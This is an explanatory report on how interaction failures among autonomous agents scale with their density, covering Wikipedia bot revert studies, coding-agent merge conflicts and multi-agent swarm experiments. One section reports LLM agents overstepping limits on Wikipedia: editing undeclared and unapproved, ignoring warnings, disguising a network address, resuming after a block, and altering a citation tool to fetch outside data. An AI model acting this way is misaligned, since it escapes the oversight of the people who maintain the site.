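# How interaction failures scale with the density of autonomous agents in a shared environment

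## What density means and how failures can scale with it

Interaction failures are bad outcomes that arise when several automated programs act on one another or on the same resource, and that none of the programs would produce alone. Two programs that maintain an encyclopedia may keep undoing each other's edits. Many programs may together send a server more requests than it can answer, and trading programs may react to one another's sales until a price collapses. Such failures have occurred for decades among simple programs that follow fixed rules, and they now occur among programs built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. More programs can be expected to bring more failures, but how many more depends on the setting. In some settings failures increase much faster than the number of programs, in others they increase at about the same rate, and in a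 few the risk to each program falls.

### Agents, shared resources and density

In this report, an agent is a program that acts on a shared environment without a person approving each action. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies the term to anything from heating controllers to the software that drives a car, but also to people and organisations, which the definition here excludes. An LLM agent is an agent whose decisions come from a large language model. A shared resource is anything several agents use or change at once, such as the pages of an encyclopedia, the bandwidth of a network, the list of open offers on a stock exchange or a code repository.

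An interaction failure is, by definition, one that no agent would produce alone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise includes among multi-agent risks those that are entirely absent when agents operate individually. In an April 2026 incident described in *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started 11 coding agents at once on a single account with a model provider, and three of them failed with connection errors. The provider had enough capacity to serve all 11 in turn, and the researchers estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the three failures. If a coding agent writes a faulty program by itself, that is not an interaction failure, however many copies of the agent are running.

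Density is the number of agents, weighted by their activity, relative to the size or capacity of the shared resource. Road traffic is an everyday example. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) put between 10 and 40 identical cars on a 314-metre ring with no junctions or narrow stretches, and asked students to drive them safely at about 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars or fewer, but with 28 or more, jams formed and travelled backwards around the ring, even though only the number of cars had changed.

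The experiment also shows why counting agents is not enough to measure density. The ring jammed at between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, whereas a real expressway jams at about 25. Expressway cars travel about three times as fast and need about three times the gap, so each takes up more of the road. Similarly, an agent that edits a thousand pages a day adds more to density than one that edits ten. Density alone also doesn't determine the outcome, because the critical density depends on how the agents behave. On the first day of the experiment, the students drove with extreme caution, and the fluctuations in speed that mark a jam did not increase even as the number of cars rose to 40. Tadaki and colleagues left those sessions out of their main analysis, which was reasonable for a study of normal driving.

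### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by what the agents want. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that do not fit together. Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and miss an available outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although someone wanted them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high at the customer's expense.

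The report illustrates miscoordination with a small driving experiment. The researchers trained one language model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters (77.5%), while two models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The specialised models shared the goal of letting the emergency vehicle through, and either convention would have worked if both had followed it.

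The distinction affects what can be done about a failure. If agents share a goal, one can announce a plan and the others can follow it. Hammond and colleagues point out that the leader then has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. Agents with different goals may have reasons to lie or deviate. When agents collude, better communication between them may contribute to the failure. The kind of failure is not always clear from the agents' behaviour. For example, two Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits may serve operators who disagree, or operators who want the same thing but have never compared their rules.

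### Counts, rates and severity

"Failures rise with the number of agents" can mean that any of at least three measures rises. The first is the total number of interaction failures in a given period. The second is the failure rate per agent, which is that total divided by the number of agents. The third is the failure rate per interaction, which is the total divided by the number of times agents met. The 77.5% in the driving experiment is a rate per interaction, and because the experiment always used two agents, it gives no information about the effect of density.

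Totals and per-agent figures can move in opposite directions. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of LLM agents on tasks that required them to share information, at no loss to the sender, and then doubled the group from 10 agents to 20. Groups running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 161 completed tasks to 293, but output per agent fell from 16.1 tasks to 14.6. Groups running DeepSeek-R1 completed about as many tasks with 20 agents as with 10 (82 against 84, with wide variation between runs), so output per agent roughly halved. Six of the eight models lost output per agent and two gained slightly. A scripted policy of perfect cooperation almost doubled its total, from 204 to 400, which suggests that the losses came from the agents rather than the task. Lost output is only an indirect measure of failure, but the totals alone would make doubling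 the group look mostly successful.

Failure counts don't measure severity. Darius and colleagues use "risk" in the technical sense, which combines an event's probability with the extent of its impact, and they reserve "systemic" for events with very large consequences, even improbable ones. Suppose a system has a hundred failures a day that cost one dollar each, and one failure every thousand days, on average, that costs a million. The small failures cost $100 a day and the rare one averages $1,000 a day, but a hundred-day study would have about a 90% chance of missing the rare one.

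### The pair-counting rule

Simple arithmetic gives a baseline for how often agents will get in each other's way. Suppose that *n* agents each edit *k* objects a day, picking them at random from a stock of *M*. Take any two of the agents. For each edit that one of them makes, the other makes on average *k*/*M* edits to the same object. The first agent makes *k* edits, so the two can expect *k*²/*M* collisions a day. Each of the *n* agents can pair up with *n* − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Hence:

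expected collisions per day = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *k*²/*M*

With 100 edits per agent per day, the rule gives these figures:

| Agents | Objects | Pairs | Collisions per pair | Collisions per day | Collisions per day, divided by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 45 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 4,950 | 0.1 | 495 | 4.95 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 4,950 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 0.495 |

Ten times as many agents sharing the same number of objects produce 110 times as many collisions, and the rate per agent rises elevenfold. If the number of objects also grows tenfold, total collisions rise only elevenfold and the rate per agent barely changes. Much of the disagreement over whether crowds of agents are dangerous could come from people having different cases in mind.

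A collision counts as a failure only if it does harm. If one collision in ten does, all the totals shrink by a factor of ten but grow in the same proportion as before. The failure rate per interaction is one in ten in every row of the table, so failures increase because the agents meet more often, not because they handle each meeting worse.

The rule also assumes that agents spread their edits evenly, which real agents seldom do. If half of all edits go to the most popular 1% of objects, collisions are about 25 times as frequent, and the 10 agents in the first row have about 114 a day. The total still grows with the number of pairs, but adding objects becomes less useful. A million new objects prevent few collisions if the agents keep editing the same popular thousand.

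*The Dangers of Replication and a Solution* (Gray, Helland and colleagues, 1996) analyses databases that keep a full copy on each of *N* computers and let any computer change any record. When the computers work offline by day and exchange their changes at night, the number of clashes that someone has to reconcile grows as *N*²*k*²/*M*. This matches the pair-counting rule except for a factor of two, which arises because the formula counts each clash at both of the computers involved.

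Gray and colleagues also described a case in which failures grow faster than the number of pairs. If a change must reach all *N* copies before it takes effect, it takes *N* times as long and keeps records locked while it runs. Deadlocks, in which transactions wait for one another in a circle and none can proceed, then grow with the cube of *N*, so ten times as many computers produce a thousand times as many deadlocks. If the database grows in step with the number of computers, deadlocks increase only tenfold. By the same equations, ordinary waits, which merely delay a transaction, would still grow with the square of *N* in this larger database, so mild and serious failures can scale differently within one system. These results come from a model, not measurements. Gray and colleagues assumed that all records are equally popular and ignored message delays, and both simplifications make the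 results look better than they would be in practice.

### Four patterns, and how to tell them apart

The total number of failures may grow in proportion to the number of agents, so that the rate per agent stays flat. This happens when each agent deals with a fixed number of others, however large the population. Disease ecologists make the same distinction. *Experimental investigation of alternative transmission functions* compares models in which each animal's contacts rise with density to models in which they stay constant. *Frequency‐dependent transmission of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans in eastern newts* reports an experiment that varied the density of newts exposed to a fungus. The constant-contact model fitted best, at least over the densities tested.

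When any agent can conflict with any other over a resource of fixed size, total failures grow with the number of pairs of agents, so each agent's failure rate rises roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

Failures may also be rare up to some density and common just above it. This happened in the ring of cars, and it also happens when a service with a fixed limit is overloaded. When Agyemang and colleagues simulated a model provider that accepted 50 requests a minute, no agent failed in a group of 5, but every agent failed in groups of 10, 20 and 50. The jump was abrupt partly because a simulated agent stopped permanently at its first fatal error. A threshold can also arise when contacts increase smoothly with density. In the simplest model in *The shape of the contact–density function matters when modelling parasite transmission*, the number of new infections that each case causes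 is proportional to population size. An outbreak dies out if that number is below one and spreads if it is above one. If contacts per animal do not change with density, there is no such threshold. The same reasoning should hold for any failure that one agent can pass to another.

Finally, the failure rate per agent may fall as agents are added. In the best-known example, a cyclist's risk of injury tends to be lower where more people cycle. Studies consistently find this "safety in numbers", according to *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed*, but the mechanism is still too poorly understood to call the relationship causal. Among programs, adding agents that check or repair the work of others could have a similar effect.

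Telling these patterns apart requires measurements at several population sizes. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, total failures have a slope of one if they grow in proportion to the number of agents, and close to two if they grow with the number of pairs. Two sizes, as in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, are enough to show that something changed but not which pattern it follows, because many curves fit two points. Locating a threshold requires small steps near the jump and repeated runs, since the ring with 28 to 30 cars sometimes flowed and sometimes jammed. Enlarging the resource along with the population also helps, because the failure rate per agent should then level off if pairs are the cause. The measurements also have to count failures. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that the total number of reasoning turns in a group of LLM agents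 grows as a power of the number of agents, but this measures effort, not how often the agents went wrong.

Comparing small systems with large ones can mislead about how any one system changes as it grows, as research on cities shows. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, compared the built-up area of 19 cities with their populations. Across the cities at any one date, the slope was between 0.5 and 0.7, as if cities grew denser as they grew larger. Yet within each city, area rose roughly in proportion to population over time. The slope across cities equals the average slope within them plus two correction terms, which vanish only if large cities do not differ systematically from small ones in other respects. Similarly, *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (2017) pooled data on traffic delays from 101 American cities and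 found a steep overall trend that none of the cities followed.

The table above can mislead in the same way. If one site has 10 agents and 100,000 objects, and another has 100 agents and a million objects, an observer who compares them sees 4.5 collisions a day at the first and 49.5 at the second. The slope is close to one, so the observer concludes that the rate per agent is flat. But if the smaller site added 90 agents and no objects, it would have 495 collisions a day.

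Following a single system over time removes the differences between sites, but other things change as the system grows. Marquis and Barthelemy also examined the total wages paid in each American city. Between 1969 and 2015, wages rose so much faster than population that the slope within cities averaged between 4 and 5, against 1.13 in a comparison across cities in 2006. Few people would attribute all of that to population growth. For cycling, Aldred, Goel and colleagues (2017) noted in *Contextualising Safety in Numbers* that the evidence came from comparing places, and that there was little evidence that risk falls in a given place as cycling there increases. The most convincing design therefore deliberately changes the number of agents while holding the resource, the tasks and the agents' rules fixed.

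Where nobody can run that experiment, ordinary variation in traffic within one system is a fair substitute. *Keeping master green at scale* (2019) uses nine months of data from the ride-hailing company Uber to plot the probability of a conflict in its code repositories against the number of changes in progress at once. However, busy hours may differ from quiet ones in other ways, and a probability cannot rise above one, so it hardly increases once collisions are common. With 10 agents and 4.5 expected collisions a day, the chance of at least one is already about 99% if collisions are independent. Records of only whether each day had a collision would therefore look almost the same for 10 agents as for 100.

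## Conflicting edits: bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia stores every past version of every page, so it has an unusually complete record of agents working on a shared resource. Volunteers write and run these agents, called bots, to repair links, remove vandalism, sort articles into categories and post notices. A revert is an edit in which a bot or a person undoes someone else's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. Two research teams looked for interaction failures in reverts between bots and reached very different conclusions.

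### How two bots can undo each other for years

A typical maintenance bot checks a page against a rule and edits the page if it breaks the rule. Two bots conflict when no version of the page satisfies both their rules. Each bot then keeps correcting the other's edits until a person steps in. This can happen even if neither bot malfunctions, and each would do useful work if it ran alone.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) traced one such cycle, between Mathbot and FrescoBot, in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. Mathbot maintained alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics. It wrote each link in a long form that gives the target page and the displayed text separately, even when the two were identical. FrescoBot shortened these redundant links. Mathbot updated its lists daily and FrescoBot ran every month or two, so the pair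 exchanged 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. Then someone raised the problem on a discussion page and a developer fixed it. The two developers did not disagree about what the lists should contain, so this was miscoordination rather than a conflict of goals.

The slower bot sets the pace of such a cycle, so when both bots respond quickly, the same number of reverts takes days. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to dead references, but a bug caused it to delete part of each reference instead. On the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, AnomieBOT repaired the references and CyberBot II broke them again 41 times in four days. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages before CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug.

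### Counting reverts in 13 languages

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, tried to measure how common such conflicts are. They analysed 13 language editions from Wikipedia's launch in 2001 to 2010, or slightly later for some editions. They computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for every version of every article. If a new version had the same hash as an older one, somebody had restored the older text. They then recorded a revert against whoever had made the first edit after the restored version. To find the bots, they collected 6,627 accounts that had "bot" in their names or official bot status, checked their user pages and kept 1,549.

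Over the decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Bots averaged 24 such reverts on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. The difference between bots and humans is mostly due to how much bots edit. On English Wikipedia, reverts of other bots made up about 0.2% of bot edits, while reverts among humans made up 7.9% of human edits.

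Activity also explains most of the gap between the German and Portuguese Wikipedias. The Portuguese figure is nearly eight times the German one per bot but only about one and a half times per edit (0.6% versus 0.4%), because the average Portuguese bot made roughly five times as many edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues write that the difference disappears once activity is taken into account. That slightly overstates the result, but their point stands and is the reason for weighting density by activity.

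Successive reverts between bots were typically about a month apart, whereas humans often responded within minutes or a day. Bots also tended to revert each other in turn, while among humans one editor usually did all the reverting.

### What the study shows about density

Nobody varied the number of bots on purpose, but the data allow two comparisons, one over time and one between editions.

The number of bots and the volume of their edits grew from 2003 to 2008 and then levelled off. Reverts between bots kept rising, so reverts per bot rose too. The share of bot pairs in which each had reverted the other stayed level or increased slightly. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots were not interacting more efficiently and that their owners had not learned to spot conflicts sooner.

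The total appears to grow faster than the number of agents, but it kept rising after the population had stopped growing, so a larger population cannot explain the continued increase. The accumulation of old edits is a plausible explanation. A bot can undo an edit made years earlier, so the stock of edits open to reversal grows even if the same bots keep working at the same pace. The pair-counting rule leaves this out because it matches only edits made on the same day. Geiger and Halfaker found that the median time before one bot reverted another's edit on English Wikipedia rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. They attribute the later part of that rise to the removal of old links and perhaps to fewer real conflicts.

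Tsvetkova and colleagues also suggested that conflict is more likely in editions with fewer bots, although coordination ought to be easier there. They took pairs of bots that had exchanged more than five reverts and sorted them by how fast and how evenly the reverts went back and forth. In the six editions with the fewest bots, 25% to 31% of these pairs were well balanced, compared with 12% to 23% in the other seven. They noted that bots are more active in small editions and so more likely to meet.

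That second inference does not hold up. Balance describes how two bots divide the reverts between them once they have exchanged several. Two bots that have each reverted the other ten times are perfectly balanced whether they are the only such pair in the edition or one of a thousand. The study's supplementary table has a more direct measure:

| | Six editions with fewest bots | Seven editions with most bots |
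|---|---|---|
| Bots per edition | 104 to 132 | 151 to 319 |
| Reverts of other bots, per bot (mean of editions) | 84 | 93 |
| Reverts of other bots, as a share of bot edits (median) | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Reverts per bot are about the same in both groups and vary much more within each group than between them. German and Portuguese Wikipedia had similar numbers of bots (178 and 164) but were at opposite ends of the range. Only the slightly higher share per edit in the small editions supports the researchers' interpretation, and that support is weak.

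An edition with fewer bots can also have a higher density of them. Small editions have fewer pages, and bots do more of the editing there, so an edition with 106 bots could be more crowded than one with 319. The 13 editions are not separate cases, because many bots worked in several languages. The editions' bot counts add up to 2,127, but the researchers identified only 1,549 bots. The same few bots made most of the reverts in every edition. Most of them maintained the links between languages, so one disagreement could appear in many editions at once.

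The rate per bot, then, looks roughly flat across editions. Like the comparisons between cities, this comparison does not show what would happen if one edition doubled its bots and nothing else changed.

### Most reverts were not conflicts

All of these figures treat a revert as a sign of conflict. Geiger and Halfaker tested that assumption on a new dataset, which ran to the end of 2016 and covered seven editions. It contained 561,936 reverts between bots in articles, of which 244,793 were on English Wikipedia. They first asked how often the same two bots had reverted each other on the same article:

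| Reverts by the same pair on one English article | Number of reverts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no response | 228,198 | 93.2% |
| Two | 13,012 | 5.3% |
| More than two | 3,583 | 1.46% |

Sustained exchanges were about as rare across all seven editions, at 1.48%. On English Wikipedia, half of the reverts undid an edit more than 138 days old.

The researchers read individual cases to find out what the bots were doing, then classified the rest by matching the bots' edit summaries against more than 60 text patterns. They checked random samples by hand. Two routine jobs, repairing redirects and updating links between languages, accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in the seven editions. Redirects are pages that forward a reader from an alternative title to the main article.

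A page about relations between Japan and the United States shows how repairing a redirect can look like a fight. In 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title. An old redirect now led to another redirect instead of the article, so Xqbot pointed it at the new title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the redirect back. The redirect's text was now identical to an earlier version, so any method based on fingerprints counts this as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. Yet both bots ran the same code for the same purpose, and either would have made both edits. Researchers from the first study had mentioned this pair in media interviews as an example of conflict.

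Other apparent fights are also a division of labour. When an administrator locks a page, one bot adds a notice, and another removes the notice when the lock expires. These reverts cluster at 7 and 30 days, the two most common lock lengths.

The largest apparent attack was a planned clean-up. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission in February, described exactly which links the bot would remove, and obtained approval within two days. The links had become redundant, and Addbot completed the job without major objections. Addbot's work falls outside the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, so it did not inflate their averages, but their method would have counted it as conflict. It also shows how badly yearly totals can mislead. Reverts between bots in English articles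 rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, largely because people were removing a source of trouble. (The total for 2013 is smaller than Addbot's own, probably because it covers only articles and counts one undone edit per revert.)

Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4% of the reverts in articles were real conflicts, a ceiling that includes every revert they could not classify. If they count only reverts that happened within 180 days and were part of a repeated exchange, the share falls to about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts across the seven editions. If the same shares held in the earlier decade, an average English bot's 105 reverts would include about 0.5 to 4 conflicts.

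The replication also has weaknesses. Edit summaries describe what a developer meant a bot to do, and CyberBot II kept labelling its edits as source rescues while it deleted the sources. The researchers worked mainly in English, and nearly all the conflicts they identified were on English Wikipedia, which may reflect where they could recognise conflicts as much as where conflicts occurred. Counting repeated reverts on a single page also misses disputes that affect thousands of pages once each. Still, only an error in classifying redirects and language links could be large enough to restore the original findings, and the team published its code and samples for others to check.

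### The conflicts that remained

The real cases had several causes. Mathbot and FrescoBot followed incompatible rules, and CyberBot II had a bug. Cydebot and RussBot received contradictory instructions in August 2009, after editors decided to rename a category of video games. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to change a setting that RussBot relied on. RussBot moved the articles back and Cydebot moved them again, until RussBot's developer noticed.

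Mathbot was also involved in a dispute that no change to the code could have settled until the people involved agreed on a goal. English Wikipedia discourages links to redirects and to pages that merely list the possible meanings of a term. Mathbot's lists contained both kinds of link, and other bots kept replacing them. Mathbot's developer defended the links as useful to editors who worked on mathematics. After two months and 17,500 words of discussion, Mathbot's main lists followed the general rule, and its developer kept separate lists for those editors.

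Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, usually quickly. Geiger and Halfaker did not measure whether such conflicts become more common as the number of bots grows. No published count compares real conflicts with the number of active bots, though one might expect conflicts to grow with the number of pairs of bots, since it takes two bots to have incompatible rules.

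### Approval and a shared database

Wikipedia's controls on bots help to explain why so few conflicts lasted. English Wikipedia has had a volunteer committee, the Bot Approvals Group, since about 2004, and a bot may perform a task only after the group approves it. Under the bot policy as it stood in 2024, an operator describes the task and shows that other editors support it, and the group then normally allows a short supervised trial. Operators must answer complaints, and any administrator may block an unapproved bot. A bot should not exceed 20 edits a minute without explicit permission, and non-urgent jobs should run slowly enough for people to review the edits.

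One provision of the policy addresses cycles like the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot. It discourages bots from making purely cosmetic edits, which change nothing for readers or for the running of the site. Under the policy, reverting a cosmetic edit is also cosmetic, and the right response is to contact the operator. This damps the cycle by bringing in a person instead of letting a bot react automatically.

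Tsvetkova and colleagues blamed the disagreements on the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate. This understates the role of the approvals group, which existed for most of their study period. However, reviewers examine one task at a time and cannot test it against every other bot, and Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other for two and a half years under this system. Most larger editions also run their own approval process, while the bots that maintained language links had to work across all of them.

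The second restraint changed how Wikipedia stored the links that the bots edited. Until 2013, each article carried its own list of links to the same topic in other languages. A topic with articles in 13 languages needed 156 links (13 × 12), and if one edition renamed its article, bots had to correct the lists in the other 12. Editions also had slightly different naming conventions, which Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected was the cause of the bots' conflicting edits. Wikidata, a database that all the editions share, replaced those lists with one record per topic. The 156 links became 13 entries, and a renaming now requires one correction. Addbot's job was to delete the old lists.

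The effect depended on how much of each edition's bot activity concerned language links. On Chinese Wikipedia, these links accounted for 89% of reverts between bots, and the annual total fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. On English Wikipedia, they accounted for 49%, and redirects for most of the rest. The English total for 2016 was 13,245, almost the same as in 2010. Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote that the conflict they observed probably no longer occurred, because bots that linked languages had produced most of it. They left open whether it had moved to Wikidata along with the links.

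### LLM agents since 2026

Both restraints assume that operators declare their bots, but LLM agents have begun to edit Wikipedia undeclared. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian, reports that in March 2026 an account of that name created several articles and edited others on topics such as AI safety. After volunteers who review new articles recognised its text as machine-written, the account posted that it was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. One editor stopped it with a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and another blocked the account. Gizmodo reports that the block was for unapproved bot scripts. When the agent resumed posting on its discussion page, the string no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the code. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings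 and disguised its network address, and they blocked it too.

English Wikipedia tightened its rules that same month. The previous guideline prohibited only articles that an LLM had written from scratch, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The new one prohibits LLM-written content in articles more generally, with exceptions for translation and for light copy-editing of an editor's own text. A person must review the suggested changes, and the model may not add content of its own. In June, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia does not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing articles (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

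On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, disclosed a larger episode in which agents that it believes OpenAI operated made unapproved edits. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's statement that almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which general readers do not see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to fetch data from other sites through it. Some agents also left notes about their tasks on a note-taking service that the Foundation hosts. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that the Foundation found no sign that this had led to coordination.

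The failures in these cases were between LLM agents and the people who maintain the site. No LLM agents undid one another's edits, so the cases provide no evidence about how conflict among LLM agents changes with density. They do suggest that the existing limits will be harder to apply. Some editors quoted by The Wikipedian argued that the rule against bot-like editing already covers LLM agents, while others replied that an agent can edit as slowly as a person. A speed limit on each account does little against many slow accounts, because by the pair-counting rule, a thousand agents making ten edits a day each collide about as often as ten agents making a thousand edits a day each.

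Conflict among LLM agents would also be harder to measure. Tsvetkova and colleagues identified bots largely by their account names, which would miss undeclared agents. Like Geiger and Halfaker, they counted an edit as a revert only if it returned the page to exactly the same text as an earlier version. Bots with fixed rules often restore text exactly, but two LLM agents could reverse each other's changes to a paragraph many times in different words, and this method would detect no reverts.

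## Conflicting edits: LLM agents on a shared codebase

Conflicts among LLM agents are easier to count in software than in an encyclopedia, because version control systems store every version of the code and flag clashing changes. Conflicts therefore leave a record even if neither agent restores an earlier version. Companies now routinely run many coding agents on one project, and a few research teams have deliberately varied the number of agents.

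### How changes merge, and how merges fail

Most projects manage their code with Git, which keeps the agreed version on a main branch. To change it, an agent creates a separate branch, edits the code there and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the main branch. Git compares both branches with the last version they had in common. If only one branch has changed a passage, Git takes that change. If both have changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide what the combined text should be.

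Changes can also clash without a merge conflict. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish textual conflicts from build conflicts and semantic conflicts. In a build conflict, Git merges the edits cleanly but the program no longer compiles. This happens, for example, when one agent adds a required input to a function while another agent, working in a different file, adds a call without that input. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but does the wrong thing because one change relied on something the other altered. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) looks for such cases by running hidden tests on cleanly merged patches from separate agents. It traces the failures to stale information, since an agent working on its own copy can't see what the others have changed.

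Only tasks that depend on one another can fail in this way. If neither of two tasks changes anything that the other relies on, two agents can do them in any order and combine the results. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) shows the difference by comparing single agents with teams, in which a main agent could delegate work to others. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One set of tasks was to write Python libraries, which hidden tests checked one module at a time. After five minutes the teams passed 47% of these tests and the single agents 17%. The other set was to rebuild whole programs, and no test could pass until a file connecting all the modules existed. The teams wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for the single agents, and had no early lead. On both sets the teams finished only one to three percentage points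 ahead, at more than three times the cost.

### Agent pull requests on GitHub

Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding products, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, opened in 2,807 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. The share was about 53% in repositories with fewer than 6 agent pull requests in total and about 90% in those with more than 100. The number of overlapping pairs of pull requests can keep growing even as this share nears 100%, and ten very active repositories accounted for 91% of the 580,913 pairs.

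The researchers then replayed the merge for 716 pairs, one from each repository. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of the pairs in which both pull requests came from the same product, and in 41.7% of those from different products. In about 42% of Git's conflict reports, one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created the same file with different contents. Because each repository supplied only one pair, the rates don't show whether a given pair is more likely to conflict in a busier repository.

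Xu and colleagues call these rates a lower bound because they leave out build and semantic conflicts. But the rates are too high as a measure of how often agents conflict with each other. Their follow-up paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that in 79 of 167 conflicts the two pull requests had not edited any of the same files. This can happen when two branches start from different versions of the main branch. The newer branch contains everything merged in between, and the older branch may conflict with those changes rather than with the other agent's work. The researchers could isolate the agents' own changes in 48 of the 79 cases, and all 48 merged cleanly. That leaves at most 119 conflicts between the agents' own changes, or about 17% of pairs instead of 23%.

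Even a modest conflict rate per pair makes conflicts likely when many pull requests are open. If any two open pull requests had a 10% chance of conflicting, independently of the rest, one that was open alongside ten others would have a 65% chance of conflicting with at least one of them. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset of simulated merges between agent pull requests and their target branches, shows that larger pull requests also conflict more often. This is another reason to weight density by activity.

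### Building a game with 10 to 80 agents

The GitHub data come from projects that differ in many ways besides the number of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately varied that number. Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all the agents in a swarm shared a code repository and a discussion forum. Each swarm ran for 12 hours on one of five Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Sonnet 5.

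The share of pull requests that reached the main branch fell as the swarms grew, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, their swarms opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Swarms of the newer models merged most of the pull requests they opened.

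For the older models, the failure rate per pull request rose with density. If each agent opened about as many pull requests in a large swarm as in a small one, total failures also grew faster than the number of agents. It is unclear whether they grew as fast as the number of pairs of agents, because Anthropic reports curves averaged over three versions of the instructions, without estimating their slope. Some of the unmerged pull requests may also have been unfinished or bad.

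The newer models could tolerate a density of agents at which others got stuck, but they avoided conflict in different ways. To measure how much each agent shared code, Anthropic looked at the files it had worked on and averaged the proportion of each that other agents had written, giving more weight to files that were mostly the agent's own. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18, and an agent that never touched a shared file would score zero. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests largely because they kept to their own files. Each new agent brought its own files to edit, so under the pair-counting rule, adding agents caused few extra collisions. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while sharing a relatively large amount of code.

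The games were poor under every model, even when the merge rate was high. Anthropic calls their interfaces inscrutable, and none of the games ran at a speed suited to human players. Agents that never touch each other's files have fewer chances to notice that the parts don't fit together.

### 45 agents searching for bugs

In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm of 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, again with a virtual machine each and a shared forum. The parts of the task were largely independent, so if one agent missed a flaw, the others could still find different ones. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The swarm kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and some agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

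With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws. A standard approach, in which separate agents each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating, found 21. Most of this nearly 13-fold difference came from the swarm's use of more tokens and its wider search, rather than from cooperation. The swarm processed 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, while the separate agents processed 6.5 million, which accounts for a factor of about four. The swarm could also search anywhere, and about half of its findings lay outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the separate agents, which accounts for a factor of about two. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.5. Anthropic regards the two methods as comparable in tokens per flaw within the core directories.

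Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found. The two methods seem to complement each other. Anthropic did not vary the size of the swarm, so the experiment cannot show whether 90 agents would have found twice as many flaws or spent more of their time rediscovering the same ones.

### Smaller teams on joint tasks

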